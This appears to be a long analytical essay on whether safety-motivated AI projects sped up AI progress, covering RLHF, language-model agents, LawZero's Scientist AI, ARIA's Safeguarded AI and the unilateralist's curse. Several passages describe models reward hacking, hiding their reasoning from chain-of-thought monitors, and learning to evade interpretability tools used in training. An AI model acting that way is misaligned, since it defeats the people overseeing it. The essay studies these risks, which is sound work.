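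The labs' papers support the outline of this account. Christiano, Leike and Schulman co-wrote the InstructGPT paper of 2022. The title of DeepMind's Sparrow paper presents the work as a way of improving alignment. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's first paper said that researchers had once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because highly capable general-purpose systems did not exist. To tackle it, Anthropic built the assistant that preceded its chatbot Claude. The June 2023 report *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* names ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude as the applications that brought RLHF to public attention.

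Papers are weaker evidence about motives, since a lab can describe the same work as safety research or as product development. The main evidence about the private disagreements over scaling is still the recollections of Ngo and of the people he and the two journalists spoke to.

### Did RLHF make the difference?

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, but denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, so researchers needed to learn how to train systems on such judgements. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would at best have delayed progress. He believed people would have spent longer underestimating what models could do, and progress would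 have been more abrupt once they noticed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training, in which a model copies examples of good dialogue, would have produced a very similar effect.

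Ngo thinks the InstructGPT results refute this. OpenAI found that people preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo assumes the larger model had supervised training, which would mean the gap was due to RLHF alone. But the InstructGPT paper's summary compares the small model with the original GPT-3, so the gap also includes the effect of the supervised examples InstructGPT was trained on. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same people who then compared the outputs. Ngo accepted that allowing for this could shrink the 100-fold figure a lot.

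Habryka later pointed to the chatbot code-named Sydney, which Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023 and which sometimes gave erratic and hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have mattered more for preventing bad answers than for improving good ones, and companies care a lot about bad answers when deciding whether to release a chatbot. RLHF probably made chatbots easier to release, but nobody has shown how much worse a carefully made supervised version would have been.

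The two men's views moved closer when they compared numbers. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly towards human-level AI and that ChatGPT might have drawn more companies into the race. Both estimates cover only the release of ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF or of language models as a whole.

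They also disagreed about whether others would have done the work anyway. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself safety-motivated and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that the work was removing a commercial obstacle. He said that an RLHF team at an organisation without close ties to Christiano would be better evidence.

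Habryka recalled an earlier conversation in which Christiano argued that RLHF was unlikely to be commercially important, because otherwise more people who cared mainly about capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering. If he remembered correctly, Christiano was probably wrong to draw this conclusion from other people's inaction, because few companies had yet seen what the technique could do.

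Christiano admitted to one large miscalculation. He had expected experiments on debate and on splitting up questions to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than they needed. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on methods suited to small models. He also thought his critics had a stronger case against safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all than against RLHF in particular.

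### The case for language-model agents

In July 2023 Christiano wrote about language-model agents, another approach that he considered unusually safe, and this time he gave numbers before anyone knew the outcome. Such an agent repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result, all in ordinary words. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, should publish more about what these agents could and could not do, including test tasks, results and even small design improvements that might help others build better agents.

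Christiano thought these agents were safer for several reasons. At each step, the agent does what the model predicts people would approve of, given the goal, so developers do not have to reward it for a measurable score that it might learn to exploit. People can read the steps and intervene between them. An agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought was less likely to learn to deceive the people training it.

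He was much less sure that speeding up these agents would be good. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, later progress would be delayed by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He considered any delay from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, since researchers could then study the dangerous systems themselves. With these figures, speeding up agents breaks even, because half a day at double value makes up for the day lost now. He expected later days to be worth even more for policy work, so the table includes a case in which they are worth four times as much.

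| Days given back later | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 days now | Net effect if it is worth 4 days now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Two researchers could both have estimates within Christiano's range and still disagree about whether faster progress on agents was good or bad. With uncertainty this large relative to the likely effect, the curse would be a serious risk if many actors decided separately.

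A footnote in the post also describes a limit on how often people can use this argument. Across all kinds of AI progress, the average time given back must be zero, because speeding everything up by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. The argument can work for a neglected area where investment will soon grow anyway, but if researchers in every area expect to get half a day back, many of them must be wrong. Ngo makes a similar complaint, that people have used the argument to defend nearly every kind of acceleration.

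Christiano leaned slightly towards thinking that better agents were good for safety, but he strongly advised against working on them for the sake of safety. Capabilities researchers would look for the same improvements anyway, so a safety researcher could add little.

Christiano's "wild guess", however, was that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and governments respond more readily when they can see what AI can do. The people pushing progress fastest already knew the models well and would learn the least from published tests. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

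A margin that wide gives some protection against the curse. Suppose the benefits of publishing are half the costs, and five groups each estimate the ratio independently, with typical errors of about a factor of three. If each group publishes when it thinks the benefits exceed the costs, there is about an 80% chance that at least one wrongly publishes. If each waits until it thinks the benefits are five times the costs, the chance falls to 11%. This only works if the groups do not all make the same mistake.

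Christiano also considered whether ARC Evals would be acting unilaterally. He wrote that small groups should not take "unilateral actions contrary to consensus estimates of risk". He believed, without citing a survey, that most AI safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it. ARC Evals was more cautious than he wanted. It left out the transcripts and the details of the agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer.

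### A tenfold fall in risk?

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a bolder case for language agents, arguing that the rise of these agents should lower estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI by about a factor of ten. They said that anyone investing in AI capabilities should fund language agents rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets without finishing the race. People can tell a language agent to win the race, and it will know from human writing what that means. The agent also keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in plain language, so people can read them and shut it down if it is planning something dangerous.

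To quantify this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had broken the risk down into six steps. Assuming that human-level AI would be developed, they multiplied Carlsmith's probabilities for the last four steps, each conditional on the steps before it. They worked through one example with large reductions and one with modest ones.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
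|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems then seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall risk | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The risk falls about 200-fold in the first example and about fivefold in the second, so the tenfold figure is a judgement between them. Modest changes to several steps multiply into a large change in the total, so the result is very sensitive to any mistake that affects all the steps, such as overestimating how readable the agents will stay.

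The figures also depend on developers building AI this way, which a commenter on the post doubted. He argued that developers already used methods such as RLHF to train models on longer tasks, and that this would in effect teach the model that it was steering an agent, bringing back the old problems of misdirected goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained this way and left to act in the world would be quite different from the language agents they had in mind. Their answer defends their claim that the design is safe, but not their forecast that developers would adopt it.

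Habryka raised a similar objection to Christiano's argument. He thought that splitting tasks into readable steps added little to performance, and that the fastest way to build agents was to train them end to end, rewarding them for results in complicated environments. Agents trained this way would do more of their planning internally, and their written reasoning would become a less faithful record of it. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference, probably a smaller one than RLHF had made. He was willing to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools.

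### What happened to readable reasoning

Each of them was partly right. Since 2024, the leading labs have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This training has made a far bigger difference than Christiano expected. But the models also gained much of their ability from writing out their reasoning and using tools, as he had predicted. People could read the written reasoning to check what a model was doing.

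That check is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that no other method of overseeing models can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

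In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Habryka had expected end-to-end training to drive reasoning inside the model. This finding suggests that some of that shift would have happened without end-to-end training, because the underlying models improved. It also lends some support to Christiano's preference for getting more out of weaker models, although developers have improved the models and the agents at the same time.

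A paradigm's safety advantage can therefore shrink after the field has adopted it. In the earlier example, a lab with a 30% chance of making its paradigm prevail estimated the value of backing it at +0.5. If the models' reasoning later becomes mostly hidden and the safety benefit falls from 5 percentage points to 2, while the harm from acceleration stays at 1, the actual value was −0.4. The lab cannot undo the acceleration. The paradigm may be much less safe by the time AI becomes dangerous than it is today, so the lab should base its decision on how safe it expects the paradigm to be then.

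### Which explanation fits the record?

The curse best describes cases where some safety-motivated people held back and others went ahead. The release of ChatGPT is probably the closest case. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this, and a commenter cites an interview in which Amodei said the same, but wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. OpenAI then released its own chatbot. It is not known whether OpenAI's staff had weighed the same danger and judged it smaller, as the curse would require.

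Chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning, is another possible case. Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus knew of the technique more than a year before it became common but did not publicise it widely, out of concern about speeding up AI. A commenter says they urged EleutherAI, an open research group, to keep quiet about it too. This restraint may have had little effect. Christiano reports that several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and he thinks it spread slowly mainly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well.

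The curse is a poorer explanation for the decisions to enlarge language models and add RLHF, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all did both. If each lab had a 15.9% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step and their errors were independent, all three would approve it only 0.4% of the time. But their errors were surely not independent, because researchers moved between the labs. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. If these decisions were mistakes, the labs probably shared them, and consulting one another would not have helped much.

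RLHF also met less opposition at the time than one might now suppose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, praised a follow-up paper that used RLHF to improve summaries. He was pleased that the researchers had foreseen the method would break down if pushed too far, and had measured how. When a commenter told Ngo about this, Ngo said it moved him a little towards seeing the work as "a reasonable bet at the time".

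Ngo himself mainly blames motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do. He points out that people who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet safety researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then applied RLHF to them. He also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by leaving less unused computing power for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have added to that computing power.

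Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Christiano apparently opposed the scaling of GPT-2, and he and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later left OpenAI for a small research organisation. Ngo replies that people gain less from staying once they have spent several years at a leading lab, so leaving does not show that their earlier reasoning was sound. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a response to Ngo's wider argument, holds that when activists bring about the opposite of what they want, the causes are mostly ordinary ones. Christiano's misjudgement of how large the models had to be looks like an ordinary failure.

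Commercial competition cannot explain why the work on RLHF began, since in 2017 nobody could sell the results. It explains more of what followed ChatGPT, when Google and Microsoft began to race. Competition also has a slower effect, by changing which people and organisations gain influence. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, commented on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and deliberately published nothing about them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If groups that act gain influence and groups that hold back lose it, people who act will come to lead the field, even if nobody's judgement changes.

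Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, defended much of the early work in the same discussion. He thinks language models are a safer basis for AI than the alternatives that might have come instead, partly because they put their thoughts into words that people can monitor. He regards RLHF as the right first step, since researchers need to understand a simple method before they can tell whether a complicated one is better. He also thinks any progress on alignment will make AI more useful and so speed up its development. But he agrees that some of the good outcomes were luck, and in hindsight he finds it a weak argument that acceleration now gives time back later.

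Shared beliefs reinforced by ambition and competition probably explain the scaling of language models and the spread of RLHF better than the curse does. The curse more plausibly explains particular decisions to publish or release something that others were holding back. Whether the early work was a good bet depends on what would have happened without it, and Ngo says he cannot judge that reliably. Better records could still help distinguish the curse from the other explanations.

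| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Other safety-motivated groups considered the same step, wrote down that it would do harm and held back |
| Motivated reasoning | People's estimates of the harm fell after they joined a lab or gained a stake in the work, although they had learned nothing new |
| Commercial competition | Labs without safety aims took the same steps at the same time, and safety-motivated labs gave up precautions that cost them revenue |
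| A sound bet | Forecasts from before the decision included the acceleration cost and came close to what happened |

Christiano's 2023 post comes closest to such a forecast for language-model agents. For the earlier decisions, the best evidence may be in internal documents, such as the long case for scaling that Amodei wrote around 2018 and, according to Ngo, never released.

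## Which labs and funders are now backing a kind of AI they judge safer?

The curse can affect funders as easily as labs, because an applicant needs only one funder to agree. If ninety-nine out of a hundred foundations think an analysis of the most promising routes to human-level AI would do harm, the hundredth can still pay for it.

The bias is worst for the funders that applicants approach last. Suppose half of all proposals are harmful, every funder judges three in four proposals correctly, and applicants go to a third funder only after two others have refused. Then 56% of harmful proposals but only 6% of good ones reach the third funder, so nine in ten of the proposals it receives are harmful. It may not know that the other two funders exist. If it follows its own judgement, three quarters of the projects it funds will do harm.

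Funders often keep their refusals private. Grantmakers who support AI safety work say they do this because their judgements are subjective, other funders might copy a published refusal without thinking, and people might not apply if a refusal could affect them later. The doubts are often about the applicant rather than the project, which makes them awkward to share. Some funders never ask whether anyone else has turned the applicant down.

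A funder may have refused a project because it ran out of money rather than because it thought the project harmful, and the applicant may have improved the proposal since. In the example, if the third funder likes a project and knows that both others refused it as harmful, the chance that the project is good is 25%. If each of the others had an even chance of refusing for lack of money, whatever it thought of the project, the chance is 60%. The third funder therefore needs to know why the others refused.

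A single central funder would remove this bias, but every good project it misjudged would go unfunded, and few people would dare to criticise the funder.

### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

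The foundation was backing a lab rather than a technical design. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. The foundation thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

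The published case for the grant mentions an earlier disagreement with OpenAI over whether to distribute AI widely, but it doesn't estimate how much the grant might speed up AI. It argues for the benefit in the formula for backing a paradigm and leaves out the harm from acceleration. A funder that omits a harm can misjudge whether a project is worthwhile even if its other estimates are accurate.

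OpenAI had approached the foundation about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed this grant. It then consulted OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed these ties. The advice may still have been good, but people who choose to work at a lab probably share its view of what it can achieve, so their support is weaker evidence than an independent adviser's. The write-up does not include the other organisations' advice.

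The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described the grant as buying a seat on the board. It argued that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on much that mattered for superintelligence, and raised the concern that they would draw attention and money away from groups that were. That guess now looks wrong, since OpenAI's language models helped set the direction of the field. But the growth of those models makes the omission of any harm from accelerating AI look more serious.

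Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the purpose had been to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall.

The curse explains this grant only in part. No public record shows that other funders had considered supporting OpenAI and refused because of the danger. OpenAI also had significant money from elsewhere, so it probably would have survived without the grant. But few other funders could have given it the approval of people known to worry about AI risk, and the foundation may have been decisive in that respect. Declining to renew the grant after three years would not have undone whatever OpenAI had gained from that approval.

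### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and, again, Open Philanthropy, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, puts the funding at $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.

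LawZero has since attracted much more backing. In February, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training the main parts of its system at scale. In September, according to LawZero, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million.

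In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. They argue that today's models may pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that RLHF adds to the problem by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Their "Scientist AI" is built around a Predictor that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

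Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. First, the training data distinguish what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that has stated that its product is safe. The data record that the company said so and leave open whether the product is safe. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it has no direct incentive to slant an answer to bring about a result.

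The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer or takes an action, the Predictor compares the odds of a specified harm with the odds if the system did nothing. If the odds rise by more than a set limit, the system does not proceed. For example, if doing nothing carries a 1% chance of harm and the limit is a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks anything that would raise the chance above about 2%.

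Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster despite the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster needed 20 such errors, each with an independent one in ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. Real errors are not independent, so the proof also requires that training not push the Predictor towards such patterns, which is why it matters that training ignores the consequences of the answers.

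The proof does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes or from people misusing accurate predictions. The paper also specifies what the labelling of training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, so the safety claim depends on engineering that the paper leaves undone.

### Could someone turn the Predictor into an agent?

Someone could turn the Predictor into an agent without much difficulty by asking it which of 100 business plans is most likely to succeed, carrying out that plan and repeating the process. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not rule this out. They want any such agency to sit in separate code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each action. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also discusses how a Scientist AI might acquire agency by accident or because somebody modified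 it.

LawZero's work could advance general capabilities mainly if a rival copied the Predictor and left out the guardrail, and that risk would grow if the work succeeded. At its launch, LawZero quoted Bengio describing an approach that is "not only powerful but also fundamentally safe", and Bengio and colleagues argue that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also make it safe. If they are right, a safe Predictor would also be a very good one, and many developers would want it. So far, the July paper contains mostly requirements and proofs, which are much harder to turn into a product than a trained model or a tested recipe.

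It is uncertain whether companies will adopt these safer designs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that attempts to make AI safe by design usually differ greatly from the standard method for training leading models. Companies that have spent heavily on that method would be reluctant to start again. But the paper adds that a Scientist AI could in principle act as a guardrail for any agent, however its developer built it.

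This second use makes the project considerably more worthwhile. Suppose Scientist AI has a 5% chance of replacing today's agents, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.25 points. If there is a separate 30% chance that companies add it to their existing agents, cutting the risk by 1 point, the total expected reduction rises to 0.55 points. The project could then justify more than twice as much added risk from acceleration. But guarding another company's agent also makes that agent easier to sell, which would increase part of that risk.

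The designers' own papers discuss objections to the approach at length and contain much of the clearest criticism of it. *AI Safety* supports Scientist AI, but as one layer among several, supplemented by different and partly independent controls. This mild dissent implies that a developer who relied on the Predictor alone would be taking too much risk.

LawZero's four named donors are strong evidence that it has escaped the curse if nearly every funder it asked agreed, but weak evidence if most refused. Suppose each funder has a 15.9% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, as in the earlier model. The chance that at least four say yes is 0.3% if the founder asks five funders and about 40% if the founder asks twenty. An outsider would learn more from knowing whether other governments declined to join Canada and Germany, and why, than from the size of the commitment.

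In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He also urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He deserves credit for changing his mind at some personal sacrifice, but he now believes in a new project and faces the same temptation to play down warnings about it.

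### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It grew out of guaranteed safe AI, an approach that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and ARIA appointed him the programme's scientific director, so the programme's errors are unlikely to be independent of LawZero's.

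The approach relies on mathematical proof. Before putting an AI system in charge of part of a power grid, engineers would write a formal model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI would then have to prove that its way of running the grid stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Checking a proof is comparatively easy, even though finding it may be extremely hard, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

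ARIA's original, bolder plan was to keep frontier AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. It intended to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation to do the machine learning. It expected that organisation to have a diverse board whose main job would be to control the development and release of its algorithms, models and code. ARIA evidently foresaw that the work might have effects beyond the project, and it did not want the researchers to decide alone what to publish.

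In November 2025 ARIA dropped this part of the programme shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they did not just stop, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed to stop. His account does not mention anyone outside the agency taking part in the decision.

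This is the French physicists' replacement argument used as a reason to hold back, since ARIA need not pay for abilities that others would develop anyway. The argument is much safer when used this way, because if Dalrymple was wrong, ARIA lost some time but could try again.

Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. She also gives a further reason for the change. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" systems that check what it does, but timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA could start the paradigm on its own but could not make it prevail. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late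 2027.

### What the critics of guaranteed safety said

The programme has drawn more criticism in public than LawZero has. Andrew Dickson wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, replies to both.

The main dispute is about the formal model of the world. For a guarantee to be sound, the model must allow for everything that could happen, but if it allows for too much else, nothing can be proved safe. One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that anyone could meet both conditions for complex systems, and added that monitoring a system for unexpected behaviour would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Another asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification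 that forbids an AI to exploit it.

Defenders of the approach reply that critics are attacking too strong a version of it. The position paper accepts several levels of verification, and a guarantee can set a limit on the probability of harm rather than promise that none will occur. This answers the objection about certainty but not the one about psychology, because setting that limit still requires a model of how people respond.

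Some critics were less skeptical about software, which is far easier to model than a person. One commenter thought most of the plan was in its infancy or would need AI so capable that the plan no longer mattered, but still expected AI to help make software more secure. ARIA has since chosen cybersecurity as its first application, and its leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a firewall with a proof that it works as specified. The agency attributes the change to faster AI progress rather than to its critics, though cybersecurity is close to the part of the plan they were willing to defend.

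Dalrymple once called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", but he has since lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5% and turned to a different approach to alignment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. If a paradigm's best-informed supporter can change his views this much in about two years, funders have good reason to pay in stages.

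### A deliberate spillover

ARIA's new tools will be open source, and the agency wants frontier labs to train their models with them. Dalrymple said this would make it harder for models to cheat. A model that learns to write programs by passing tests can cheat, for instance by storing the ten answers that ten tests look for. It can't cheat a proof checker so easily, because the proof has to cover every case. He called the arrangement a "win-win" because models that became better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more valuable.

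The same training could also make models better at reasoning in general and so speed up AI development, a risk that does not come up in the interview. The risk is probably small. Ammann's reading list includes work from 2025 in which developers had already used reinforcement learning to train models to write formal proofs, so labs do not depend on ARIA for the idea. Better proofs also help defenders protect software against attacks by AI. But ARIA cannot recall an open-source tool if this judgement turns out to be wrong.

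Much of the rest of the programme carries little risk of this kind. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on the mathematics of describing uncertain systems and on certificates that a controller meets its specification. This research would do little to help a lab build a stronger language model quickly.

The agency's links with the labs deserve attention. Its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, and the chair of a parliamentary select committee said questions about conflicts of interest remained (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). This is not evidence that anything improper influenced Safeguarded AI, but a public funder that offers training material to AI companies should be able to show that people with no stake in those companies weighed the risk.

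### Interpretability in training, and brain emulation

In two other proposals, the danger depends on what other developers can copy. Developers usually check a model with interpretability tools after training, but they can also use the tools during training, to reward or penalise what the tools find. In 2026 researchers argued over whether Goodfire, an interpretability company, should be developing this second use.

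Using such a tool in training could let developers correct how a model thinks instead of only what it does, but the model may learn to evade detection. Suppose a tool can detect nine of the ten ways in which a model might deceive people. Used only as a check, it would catch most deceptive models. If a developer instead trains a model until the tool finds nothing, the model may have become honest, or it may deceive people only in the tenth way. The model might deceive people less than before, but the tool could not detect any deception that remained.

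Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tools out of training and using them only as checks, as long as those tools don't have the same blind spots as the ones used in training. Without trying the method, it is also hard to find out how quickly models learn to hide, which is an argument for experiments on small models. The unilateralist's curse applies because any lab with the right tools can go ahead alone. The immediate damage would be to that lab's own models, since other labs' tools would still work on theirs. But if the method also produced better products, competitors would have a strong reason to copy it, and labs that wanted to keep the tools as an independent check would be at a disadvantage.

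Brain emulation would mean copying the structure of a human brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its behaviour. Some people consider it a safer route to powerful AI because an emulated person would presumably start with human values. A long-standing objection is that engineers might learn how the brain processes information before anyone could copy a whole one, and use that knowledge to build more capable AI without human values. This would be the worst form of partial adoption, because the useful part would be available years before the safe part. A complete emulation would also have to arrive before other kinds of AI became dangerous, which looks unlikely at their present rate of progress.

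### How exposed are the bets?

| Bet | Can one actor take the step? | Visible disagreement | Spillover into general capabilities | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Yes, though OpenAI had other money | Some, from outside critics | High, because the money was for general support | Funding yes, endorsement no |
| LawZero | Yes to research, no to wide adoption | Limited | Low so far, high if a strong Predictor becomes available | Yes, until it releases a working method |
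| Safeguarded AI, original plan | Yes to research, no to gatekeeping | Considerable | Moderate, with a board to control release | Yes, and ARIA cancelled it |
| Safeguarded AI, present plan | Yes | Less, since it concentrates on software | Low for the theory, somewhat higher for the training tools | Not once the tools are public |
| Training with interpretability tools | Yes | Considerable | High if it improves products | Not once others have the method |
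| Brain emulation | In part, since one group can publish a useful piece | Considerable | High if partial results help ordinary AI | Not once published |

Training with interpretability tools looks like the current approach most vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. A single lab can start doing it, informed people already disagree about it, and commercial success would spread the method whether or not it was safe. Brain emulation has similar weaknesses, but it is probably too slow for a single mistaken decision to matter as much.

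ARIA's theoretical work is hardly exposed to the curse. Even if its backers have greatly overestimated its value, the likely result is wasted money, because the work gives others little they could use to speed up AI. LawZero is in a similar position for now. If the Predictor works, LawZero will face its most dangerous decision, which is whether to publish the method, license it, or keep it as a guardrail that others can query but not copy. The people choosing will have spent years on the project, and they will have most reason to trust their own judgement when a mistake would do the most harm.

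## What norms of deference have been proposed, and what does each ask?

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several norms for how a lab should weigh other people's doubts against its own confidence in a promising method it has spent years developing. Some would change what the lab believes and others only what it does, and they can lead to opposite decisions in the same case.

### The principle of conformity

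Bostrom and colleagues propose the most general norm, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or block the initiative alone. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone in the same position made it, one would expect the group to take neither too many unilateral steps nor too few.

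The principle therefore does not forbid acting alone. If five actors always refused to act, whatever they thought, they would lose every good initiative and replace a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction. Aaron Scher's *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* comes close to this mistake. It suggests, as one of several options, doing what the group is doing, so that if nobody has published a virus's genome, nobody should, a rule that would never let anyone go first if followed strictly.

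The principle concerns what is expected in advance, so a norm can satisfy it and still give the wrong answer in a particular case, as a good medical test can misdiagnose a patient. The principle doesn't specify a method, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to satisfy it.

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This works best when their disagreement comes from one of them knowing something the others don't. But communication takes time, the actors may not know the others exist, and they often still disagree after sharing everything they know.

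Actors can also adjust their beliefs. An actor may lower its estimate of an action's value because other competent people disagree with it. If it cannot reach them, it may still lower its estimate because its choice would matter only if they had all held back.

Finally, actors can defer in what they do while keeping their own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab could go on arguing that its method is safe to release but keep it private because most other labs disagree.

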